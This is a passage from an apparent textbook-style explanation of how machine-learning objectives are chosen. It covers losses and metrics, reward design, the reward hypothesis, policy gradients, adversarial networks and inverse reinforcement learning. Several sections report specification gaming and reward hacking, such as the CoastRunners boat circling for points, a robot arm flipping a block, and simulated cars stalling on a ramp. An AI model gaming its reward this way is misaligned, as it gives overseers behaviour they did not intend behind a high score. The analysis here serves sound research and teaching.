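As a statement about the mathematics, the argument goes too far. Bengio and colleagues explain that most supervised learning estimates a probability distribution over outputs for each input, and a distribution can include many right answers. Suppose 60% of translators choose one Korean sentence and 40% choose another. A model that gives the first sentence a probability of p has an average loss of

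−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when p = 0.6. At p = 0.9 it is 0.98, so a model that nearly always gave the majority's translation would do worse. A model fitted to all the training examples therefore learns the range of answers, even though each example has only one target.

A narrower objection still holds, because the model learns how often people write each answer rather than how good the answer is. If 40% of the Santa letters in the data are clumsy, the best-fitting model will write clumsy letters 40% of the time. The data also rarely contains the same request twice, so the model has to infer the range of good letters from other kinds of writing. And when training on a good letter takes probability away from other letters, the loss treats a slightly awkward letter the same as a cruel one.

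Developers can do a lot to shape what a model learns by choosing its training examples. Gulcehre calls instruction fine-tuning "highly effective", and a model trained this way can follow instructions for tasks that were not in its training data. According to ChatTube's summary, adding more kinds of task improves performance, with diminishing returns. Developers can also have a model write many answers and train it only on the best. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) mentions work that selected samples this way, for instance by whether the code ran successfully. Selecting the data adds a preference for working code without changing the loss function.

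Gulcehre's slides also state that a student who learns by imitation cannot do better than the teacher, but this is too strong when there are many teachers. If most people answer an arithmetic question correctly and the rest make different mistakes, a model that gives the most common answer will do better than the average person. But the most common letter from Santa is unlikely to be the kindest. People can often tell which of two letters is kinder without being able to write a better one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses these comparisons.

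### The loss and the measure people care about

Even where there is one right answer, the training loss may differ from the measure of success. The University of Cambridge notes describe training a network to draw a box around a bear, with the squared distance between the predicted and true coordinates as the loss. The ImageNet organisers scored boxes by overlap, dividing the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area they covered, and normally required a score above one half.

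If a predicted box is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the squared error is 400 whatever the object's size. For an object 100 pixels wide and high, the overlap is 67% and the box counts as correct. For an object 20 pixels wide and high, the predicted box misses it entirely.

This gap was larger in translation and summarisation. Researchers trained their systems to predict the next word, then judged them with scores such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which count the words and short phrases an output shares with a human-written reference. These scores depend on the whole output and, like accuracy, provide no useful gradient for training.

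The scores were themselves poor measures of translation quality. If the reference translation of a Korean sentence is "I should have studied instead of watching this movie", then "I should have watched instead of studying this movie" shares seven of its nine words with the reference but reverses the meaning. "It would have been better to study than to see this film" is a fair translation but shares only two of its twelve words. Some researchers used reinforcement learning to train directly on such scores, which removed the mismatch between loss and score, but the scores still measured quality poorly.

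Lambert and Calandra point out that language models in general have this problem, since next-token prediction scores single tokens while almost all evaluations judge the entire output. A small error rate per token can add up over a long answer. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each token and could never recover, only about 13% of its 200-token answers would be free of mistakes. Real models often recover, so this overstates the problem, but the average loss per token does not show whether they will.

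In the 2010s, adversarial training gave image generation an alternative to a hand-chosen loss. A second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and its output supplies the loss. Language model developers mostly kept their hand-chosen loss, next-token prediction, and added further stages of training. In 2025 and 2026 they still pretrained models on next-token prediction, then used rewards that score whole answers. The 2025 survey *Sailing by the Stars* describes many such arrangements. The hand-chosen loss still has some influence in these later stages, because the distance term in the RLHF objective keeps the policy close to a reference model that was trained with next-token prediction.

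## Why are some goals hard to write down as a reward?

Writing a reward requires a rule that gives good behaviour more points than bad behaviour, but it does not require a model answer. The rule for chess fits in a line, but nobody has one for a letter from Santa Claus. Whether people can write a reward depends on whether they can state the goal exactly, or can only demonstrate it or recognise it once someone has achieved it.

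### Stating, demonstrating and recognising

| Goal | Can people state it exactly? | Can they demonstrate it? | Can they recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | Yes | Only strong players | Yes |
| Cleaning a table | No | Yes | Yes |
| A backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | Not easily | No | Yes |
| A good summary | No | Yes, with effort | Usually |

Few people can beat a strong chess player, but the rules of the game are enough to score the result.

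Almost anyone can clean a table, but it is unclear how to write a reward for the task as a function of a robot's sensors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out. For instance, a robot rewarded for every object removed from the table would get the maximum reward for sweeping the plates onto the floor. Developers can get around this problem by having the robot learn from demonstrations.

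Demonstrations are little use for the backflip, because the robot's body is nothing like a person's. Christiano and colleagues instead watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

Summaries are harder to judge than backflips. A reader can see at once whether a summary is clear, but has to know the original text to notice errors or omissions.

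### Why written rewards fail

Some goals are hard to write down as a reward because people leave out parts so obvious that they have never had to put them into words. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

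Many goals also combine several aims. For driving, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. A reward has to combine all of these into one number, and passengers, cyclists and regulators would weight them differently. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) repeats a remark by Michael Littman and others that it is hard to decide how much to penalize a household robot for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

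Sometimes people know what they want but cannot measure it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system meant to improve its users' well-being. Engineers use clicks or viewing time instead, because those are easy to record. Measurement can also fail in robotics, where cameras may not capture everything relevant to the task. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a model that predicts a robot's reward from camera images. If something relevant is out of view, two different situations can produce identical images, and the model gives them the same reward. A hand-written formula that used the same images could not tell them apart either. In the study's simulated tasks, two cameras usually showed the whole scene, and a model that remembered earlier images could in principle fill the remaining gaps.

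Finally, designers fail to foresee what an agent will do. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes many bad rewards to this lack of foresight. It explains that people choose a reward by imagining the behaviour it will lead to, but they have mistaken beliefs about the agent and can't work out all the consequences.

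### A boat that never finished the race

In a well-known failure of this kind, OpenAI trained an agent in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing quickly and used it as the reward.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that it still scored about 20% higher on average than human players. The score presumably worked well enough for people because they already wanted to win the race.

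### More capable agents and flawed rewards

The boat is a single example, so it shows that such failures happen but not when to expect them. Pan and colleagues tested this more systematically in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each simulation, they wrote a "true" reward and one or more flawed proxies, for a total of nine proxies. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true rewards. To vary the agents' capability, they mainly changed the size of the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

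| Flaw in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | Proxies where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Different measure of the same thing | Average speed instead of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In four of the five bad cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one of these, self-driving cars had to join a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped on the ramp and stayed there.

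A made-up example shows why this raised the average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows all ten to 50 mph, the average is 50 mph. If the car on the ramp stays stopped, the other nine can travel at 60 mph, and the average for all ten is 54 mph. The proxy is higher even though the tenth car never reaches its destination.

Longer training could also cause harm, as larger networks did. In Riverraid, a proxy that penalized jerky movement too little worked at first, but the true reward fell with more training. Checking beforehand that the proxy and the true reward rose and fell together would not have been enough to rule out such failures, because Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, including some where the agent exploited the proxy.

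*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* gives a mathematical reason to expect that some goals will be hard to write down as a reward. Two rewards are "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise one while lowering the other. If every policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. But the theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, and training may never find it.

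The true rewards in Pan and colleagues' experiments were also formulas that someone had written. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a patient short of money. Larger networks kept the patient safer but made treatment more expensive. The researchers counted this as a failure, though many people would prefer the proxy. The experiments show what happens when one formula replaces another. The researchers could detect the damage because they had both formulas, whereas a designer normally has only the proxy.

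### Rewards for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues examined the rewards used in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, and nine of these gave enough information for two simple tests.

The first test compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher total, presumably because the points for driving half the route outweighed the penalty for crashing.

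The second test asked how often a car could crash before a reward favoured leaving it parked. The break-even point is the probability p of arriving safely at which

value of staying parked = p × value of arriving + (1 − p) × value of crashing

Suppose a self-driving car's reward is 0 for staying parked, 10 for arriving and −90 for crashing. This reward favours driving over staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. With trips of 10 km, that allows about one crash every 95 km. To require 100,000 km between crashes, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 90 to about 100,000.

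All nine rewards set a lower safety standard than the estimated record of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes. One was written for a racing game, where this comparison makes little sense, but the other eight were for ordinary driving.

One reason to keep crash penalties low is that an untrained driving agent crashes often, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

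Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This removes the most obvious loopholes, but the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm, training time and roads used during the adjustments. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that the field paid too little attention to reward design. One reason may be that many researchers never have to design a reward. Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research uses standard benchmarks that come with one.

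### Reward shaping

When the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an untrained agent may never reach it by chance. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. This can easily go wrong. If a robot gets a point for every step that brings it closer to an exit, it can step back and forth forever, collecting a point each time it steps forward.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a method that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. Moving from s to the next state s′ then earns an extra reward of

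F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the exit, the robot now earns 1 point for a step closer and loses 1 for a step away, so pacing back and forth earns nothing.

The extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged, for the following reason:

1. Over a whole run, they add up to [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …
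2. The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The same happens for every later state except the last.
3. If the potential is 0 wherever the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains.
4. This depends on the starting state alone, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

For the robot, −Φ(s₀) is 5, so every route to the exit earns the same 5 extra points.

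Shaping of this kind preserves the best policy whether the reward is good or bad. If the reward is the CoastRunners score and circling in the lagoon earns the most, circling will still earn the most after a designer adds potential-based rewards for progress along the course. Krakovna and colleagues instead treat finishing the race as the true goal and the rewards for hitting targets as shaping, which changed the best policy because it did not follow the formula.

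Of the 19 driving papers, 13 used some form of shaping. They rewarded cars for staying near the centre of the lane, for example, or penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. Of the eight shaping papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, none separated the shaping from the actual goal or discussed whether it changed the best policy. The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy assumes that the potential depends on the true state, which camera images may not fully show. *Rewarding DINO* acknowledges that its image-based rewards lose the guarantee when part of the scene is hidden.

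### Can one number express any goal?

Even a perfect designer could not write a goal down as a reward if no suitable reward existed. Rich Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that one always exists, because it holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) went further and proposed that intelligence, including knowledge, learning and perception, can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

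The reward hypothesis is trivially true in one sense. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if the goal is one particular way of behaving, a designer can give +1 for the right action in each state and −1 for any other. But to write that reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state.

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks with several acceptable ways of behaving cannot be expressed as a Markov reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

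Another of their examples works like this. A robot alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and has to press a different colour in each room. Either order will do. With a Markov reward, a policy's total is one amount for its choice in the first room plus another for its choice in the second. Writing each policy's total as (first room, second room), it follows that

(red, green) + (green, red) = (red, red) + (green, green)

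because each side counts every button in each room once. The two good policies therefore can't both score higher than the two bad ones. The problem disappears if the state also records the last button pressed, since the designer can then give a point for each change of colour.

The same paper also shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This result matters more for practical design, because a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may be unable to write the right reward.

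*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when the hypothesis holds. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. A Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions, the first four of which come from expected utility theory.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
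|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and happiness, if neither can be weighed against the other |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C | Preferences that go in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third outcome does not change which is better | Gathering as much food as possible with enough water on average |
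| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Never accepting any risk of a death for the sake of convenience |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1 | Pressing different colours in the two rooms |

The dispute is now mostly about whether reasonable goals have to meet these conditions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question completeness because some values may have no common measure.

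Independence fails for some goals that set a minimum. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible, provided that it gets at least 1 litre of water a day on average. Plan A brings 10 units of food a day but only half a litre of water. Plan B brings 4 units and a full litre, so the animal prefers B. Now suppose that, under either plan, the animal spends half its days at a lake that has 2 litres of water and no food. Both plans then provide enough water, but A averages 5 units of food a day and B only 2, so the animal prefers A. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological goals typically have this form and that no single reward can represent them.

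The objection to continuity comes from safety. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, replied to Silver and colleagues that one number is not enough. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, prove a version of this. If an outcome is so bad that no gain could justify any risk of it, the reward needs two numbers. The agent compares its options by safety first and uses the other number only to break ties. Few people want such a rule for everyday decisions, though. A car that followed it would never drive, since every trip carries some risk. Knox and colleagues' break-even test assumes continuity, as does asking how many kilometres per crash are acceptable.

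Goals can also be expressed without rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to a language, with logical formulas and programs as alternatives. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different reward functions can express the same preferences. Rewards are still practical because they work with many existing planning and learning algorithms.

None of these limits explains the boat's behavior in the lagoon, because the goal of finishing a race as fast as possible meets all five conditions. A reward of −1 for every second before the boat crosses the finish line would express that goal.

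## Does reinforcement learning learn its objective or only pursue it?

If a designer gave the boat-racing agent a reward of −1 for every second before the finish, the reward would already set the aim of finishing quickly, and the agent would only have to learn how to achieve it, including how to steer and take corners. In standard reinforcement learning, the agent likewise learns a policy, and often a value function, for a reward that someone else has chosen.

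Learning a value function is different from learning a goal, though people often confuse the two. A value function is a learned score for how good a situation is. Several famous game programs learned such scores but did not learn their goals.

### From checkers to MuZero

| Program | What it learned | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program (1959) | Which terms to use in a scoring formula, and their weights | The rules, the list of terms, and the value of being ahead in pieces |
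| Deep Blue (1997) | A few weights | The rules, about 8,000 features, most of the weights, and an opening book |
| TD-Gammon (1991) | A network that estimates the result | The rules, some features, and a formula for doubling the stakes |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Policy and value networks | The rules, human games, and some features |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Policy and value networks | The rules and a few settings |
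| MuZero (2019) | Policy and value networks, and a model of the game | The legal moves in the current position, and the reward |

Arthur Samuel's checkers program scored positions with a weighted sum of terms such as mobility. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes a list of 38 terms, of which the program used 16 at a time. At each move, the program compared its earlier score for the game with a newer one calculated by looking several moves ahead. If the newer score was higher, the terms that had counted in the program's favour probably deserved more weight. The program also replaced terms that seemed useless with others from the list.

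Samuel saw a problem with this, because the program was using its scoring formula to judge that same formula. He relied on the look-ahead to get round the problem, since the formula's quality mattered less the further ahead the program looked. He kept one further term, the advantage in pieces, fixed because he saw it as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the task. If the sign of that term had been reversed, the program would have learned to get better and better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

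IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, learned much less than Samuel's program had almost 40 years earlier. Like an expert system, it depended on what specialists knew. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that the team created or tuned most features and weights by hand. One feature, which was critical in the second game of the match, gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn. As an exception to the hand-tuning, an automated tool found that the weights for pawns sheltering the king were too low, and the team raised them before the match.

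TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its neural network estimated each side's chances of winning a normal game or a gammon, which counts double. After every move, training nudged the current estimate, and to a lesser extent the earlier ones, in the direction of

next estimate − current estimate

At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won therefore spread back to earlier and earlier positions.

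In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) first gave the network only the number of pieces at each point on the board. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, a program he had trained on experts' games. It became much stronger when he added Neurogammon's hand-made features, and a later version lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The training goal was slightly simpler than the real game's because Tesauro left out the rare wins that count triple and the players' right to double the stakes. He later added a formula from the 1970s to handle doubling.

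Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go in three stages, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). In the first, a policy network trained on 30 million positions to predict human experts' moves, and it got 57% right. Imitating experts is only a proxy for winning, so in the second stage the network played against earlier versions of itself for a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then won more than 80% of its games against the first-stage network. In the third stage, another network learned to predict the winner from a position. The complete program combined these networks with a search through possible moves and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

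AlphaZero learned without human games, starting from random play. Its value network learned to predict the results of its own games, and its policy network learned to favour the moves its search ranked highest. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) tested it against Stockfish, a leading chess program with hand-made features. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The same method worked for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. But as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, each trained network could play only its own game.

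The rules determined whether AlphaZero had won, but its developers still made small decisions about the goal. They scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, and they counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws. If they had scored a draw as −1 too, AlphaZero would have had reason to take large risks in even positions.

MuZero looks most like an exception, because it learned to predict rewards. AlphaZero used the rules of the game to work out what would follow from each move it considered, but MuZero had to learn a model of the game, including the reward each move would bring. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and beat the previous best method in 42 of 57 Atari video games.

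Researchers sometimes call this kind of prediction a reward model too, but it has a different role from the reward model in RLHF. Training moved each of MuZero's predicted rewards towards the reward the game actually gave. If MuZero predicted a win from a lost position, the game's result would correct the prediction. In RLHF, the policy has no true reward to observe during training and is trained on the reward model's output instead.

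In the board games, the goal of all six programs was to win, or in backgammon to win as many points as possible. In the Atari games, MuZero's goal was to maximize the game's score. Learning how a game works does not fix a score that rewards the wrong behavior. An agent with a perfect model of CoastRunners would still circle in the lagoon if that earned the most points.

### The policy gradient

AlphaGo's second stage used a policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when they score well. The same method can train a language model, with whole answers in place of moves. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives answer y to a certain prompt, and let R(y) be the score of that answer. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward:

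J = sum over y of π(y) × R(y)

Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which describes how J changes with each of the policy's weights. It takes three steps to find:

1. The weights affect the probabilities and not the scores, so ∇J = sum over y of R(y) × ∇π(y).
2. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ln π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇ln π(y).
3. Substituting this gives ∇J = sum over y of π(y) × R(y) × ∇ln π(y).

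The last line is an average of R(y) × ∇ln π(y) over answers drawn from the policy, so a program can estimate it by sampling some answers, scoring each one and averaging the products.

The score appears only as a number that multiplies another term. Training requires neither the correct answer nor a formula for how the score would change if the answer were slightly different. The number can come from the rules of chess, a clock, a person's opinion or another neural network. Using a network allows the objective itself to be learned.

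Suppose a language model chooses between two answers, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. A scores 1 and B scores 0. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each answer, and the probability of A depends on the difference d between the two logits:

p = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the same curve the caesarean program used, and d starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that training can change only d.

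- If the model writes A, the score is 1 and the gradient of ln p is 1 − p = 0.5, which gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- If it writes B, the score is 0, which gives 0.

Each happens half the time, so the average gradient is 0.25. A step of size 1 raises d from 0 to 0.25, and the probability of A rises to σ(0.25), or about 0.56.

In supervised learning, someone supplies A as the target. The gradient is then ∇ln p = 0.5, the same term with a weight of 1, and it applies at every step regardless of what the model would have written. One step of size 1 raises the probability of A to about 0.62.

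AlphaGo's first two stages differ in just this way. In the formulas that Silver and colleagues give for them, z is the result of the game:

first stage: change in weights ∝ ∇ln p(the expert's move)

second stage: change in weights ∝ z × ∇ln p(the program's own move)

The second formula makes the program's own moves more likely after a win, as if an expert had played them, and less likely after a loss.

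Reinforcement learning therefore overlaps with supervised learning. When developers fine-tune a language model only on the programs it wrote that run, the first training step is in the same direction as a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for programs that run and 0 for those that don't.

### Adversarial networks

Developers can also learn an objective without reinforcement learning. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces images, for example, and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. The discriminator tries to raise this quantity, and the generator tries to lower it:

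average of ln D(real image) + average of ln(1 − D(generated image))

If the discriminator gives real images a 0.9 probability of being real and generated ones 0.2, the total is ln 0.9 + ln 0.8 ≈ −0.33. If the generator improves until its images get 0.6, the total falls to ln 0.9 + ln 0.4 ≈ −1.02. The discriminator then has to find new differences between real and generated images, so the generator's loss keeps changing during training.

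*Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) argues for learning a loss in this way. Its goal is one method for many tasks, such as colouring black-and-white photographs or turning a sketch into a photograph. Training with the obvious loss, the squared distance between the generated pixels and the true ones, produces blurry images. Suppose a pixel on the edge of an object is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Guessing either one gives an average squared error of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25. Grey therefore minimises the loss, even though the real pixel is never grey.

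A discriminator can learn that real photographs have sharp edges and use this to identify blurry images as generated. The designer specifies only the general goal that the output be indistinguishable from reality, and the discriminator turns this goal into a loss.

Isola and colleagues tested several losses on one task, generating street photographs from maps that labelled each pixel as road, car and so on. They used a network trained on real street photographs to label the generated ones, and measured how many pixels it labelled correctly.

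| Loss for training the generator | Pixels with the right label |
|---|---|
| Distance between pixels | 42% |
| Discriminator that sees only the photograph | 22% |
| Discriminator that sees the map and the photograph | 57% |
| Discriminator that sees both, plus distance between pixels | 66% |
| (Real photographs, for comparison) | 80% |

The discriminator that received only the photograph could not penalise a realistic street that did not match the map. The generator produced nearly the same picture for every map.

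The best result combined the learned loss with a hand-written one, the distance between pixels. Isola and colleagues used absolute distance, which blurs less than squared distance, and gave it a weight of 100. They also applied the discriminator to small patches of the image. With patches 70 pixels wide, 66% of pixels got the right label. With a patch large enough to cover the whole image, only 42% did, no more than with the pixel distance alone. The learned loss helped, but how much depended heavily on how people had designed it.

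Adversarial training is also unstable. In theory, it ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image. But *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the usual conditions for reaching this point do not hold when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks. In one common failure, the generator produces only a few kinds of image.

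A discriminator also learns a narrower goal than a reward model can. Like maximum likelihood, it rewards resemblance to the examples, including any clumsy Santa letters among them. To prefer the kinder letters, a system needs information about which ones people like better.

### What reinforcement learning adds

The generator can learn from the discriminator because pixels can change gradually. *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) notes that both networks are differentiable with respect to their inputs as well as their weights. The training algorithm can therefore calculate how a slightly darker pixel would change the discriminator's output, and then which changes to the generator's weights would make the pixel darker.

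With text, this chain of calculations breaks at the sampled words between the policy and the reward model, even though the reward model is a differentiable network too. A language model choosing between "cat" and "dog" must pick one or the other, with no word partway between them. A small change in the weights alters the probabilities but usually leaves the chosen word the same. The policy gradient avoids the problem because it needs only the reward model's score for the finished answer. It therefore also works when the scorer is not a network, as with a chess result or a test of whether code runs.

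Direct preference optimisation trains a language model on human preferences with an ordinary loss function, without reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, however, the policy keeps generating new answers and receiving scores for them, and some of these answers may be better than any example people could have supplied.

One drawback is variance, meaning the estimated gradient can differ greatly from one sample to the next. In the example with two answers, suppose the scores were 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0. A is still better by one point, and the average gradient is still 0.25. But a single sample now gives either 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 or 10 × (−0.5) = −5, so training on one sample at a time would take large steps in opposite directions.

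The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average score of 10.5. A then gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so both samples produce the same update. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the average update, because raising the probability of some answers always lowers that of others by the same total. PPO uses a value function as its baseline, and GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers.

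A baseline rarely removes all the variance, especially in long tasks. AlphaGo's second stage gave every move in a won game the same credit, including the blunders. Training could identify a bad move only over many games, because the move appeared in more losses than wins. The same problem arises when a 1,000-word answer receives a single score.

The other drawback is the need to explore, since the policy can learn only from answers it samples. Suppose the model gives the better answer a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.5. Supervised learning on that answer then has a gradient of 0.999, while the average policy gradient is 0.001 × 0.999, a thousand times smaller. If the model samples 100 answers, there is only about a 10% chance that the better one is among them.

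Developers therefore prefer to start from a policy that already succeeds some of the time. AlphaGo started its second stage with the network that had learned from experts, and chatbots start with a language model already trained on a great deal of text. Self-play also makes exploration easier, because the opponent is no better than the learner. When TD-Gammon began with random moves, a game could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60, but one side always won, so even the first game produced a useful result. But if a problem is so hard that a language model scores 0 on every attempt, the estimated policy gradient is also 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

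## How is an objective learned from what people do and prefer?

A neural network trained on evidence of what people want can supply the scores for a policy gradient. People can give this evidence by doing the task or by comparing attempts at it.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from good behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it, which reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published three methods for finding such a reward in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

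Copying people's behaviour, as AlphaGo's first stage copied experts' moves, is simpler than inferring a reward from it, but a reward can apply in situations where there is no behaviour to copy. For example, someone who has worked out how much a taxi driver dislikes left turns can predict the driver's route to an address the driver has never visited.

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, which makes it difficult to infer the right one. A driver who always takes the highway to the airport may want to save time, avoid traffic lights or spare the car's suspension. A reward of zero for everything also explains the choice, because every route is then optimal. Potential-based shaping adds rewards without changing the best policy, so someone watching that policy cannot tell whether the extra rewards are there. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*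 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

To address this, Ng and Russell preferred the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This rules out a reward of zero, under which all behaviour scores equally. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still rates later maximum-margin methods as highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the rest. They do less well when the demonstrations are imperfect. If a driver takes the highway on most days and the back streets on others, no reward makes both routes clearly the best choice.

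### The maximum-entropy version

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with imperfect behaviour by having the reward predict how likely each route is, instead of which single route is best. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The researchers described every route by 22 features, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and defined its reward as a weighted sum of these features. They found the weights as follows:

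1. The model's routes must have the same features, on average, as the drivers' real routes. If the drivers averaged two right turns a trip, so must the model.
2. Many ways of assigning probabilities to routes meet this requirement. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, which means the one that spreads probability most evenly. It therefore has no preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.
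3. On a road map, where each turn has a certain result, this choice always takes the form

P(route) = exp(reward of the route) / sum of exp(reward) over all routes

4. Training then looks for the weights that make the drivers' real routes most probable. If the model makes more left turns than the drivers did, training lowers the reward for a left turn.

Suppose a driver has only two routes and takes the highway on seven days out of ten. The formula gives the highway a probability of 0.7 when its reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A reward of zero for both routes no longer explains the behaviour, because it predicts 50% and gives an average loss of 0.69 instead of 0.61. Some ambiguity remains, because rewards of 10.85 and 10 fit exactly as well as 0.85 and 0.

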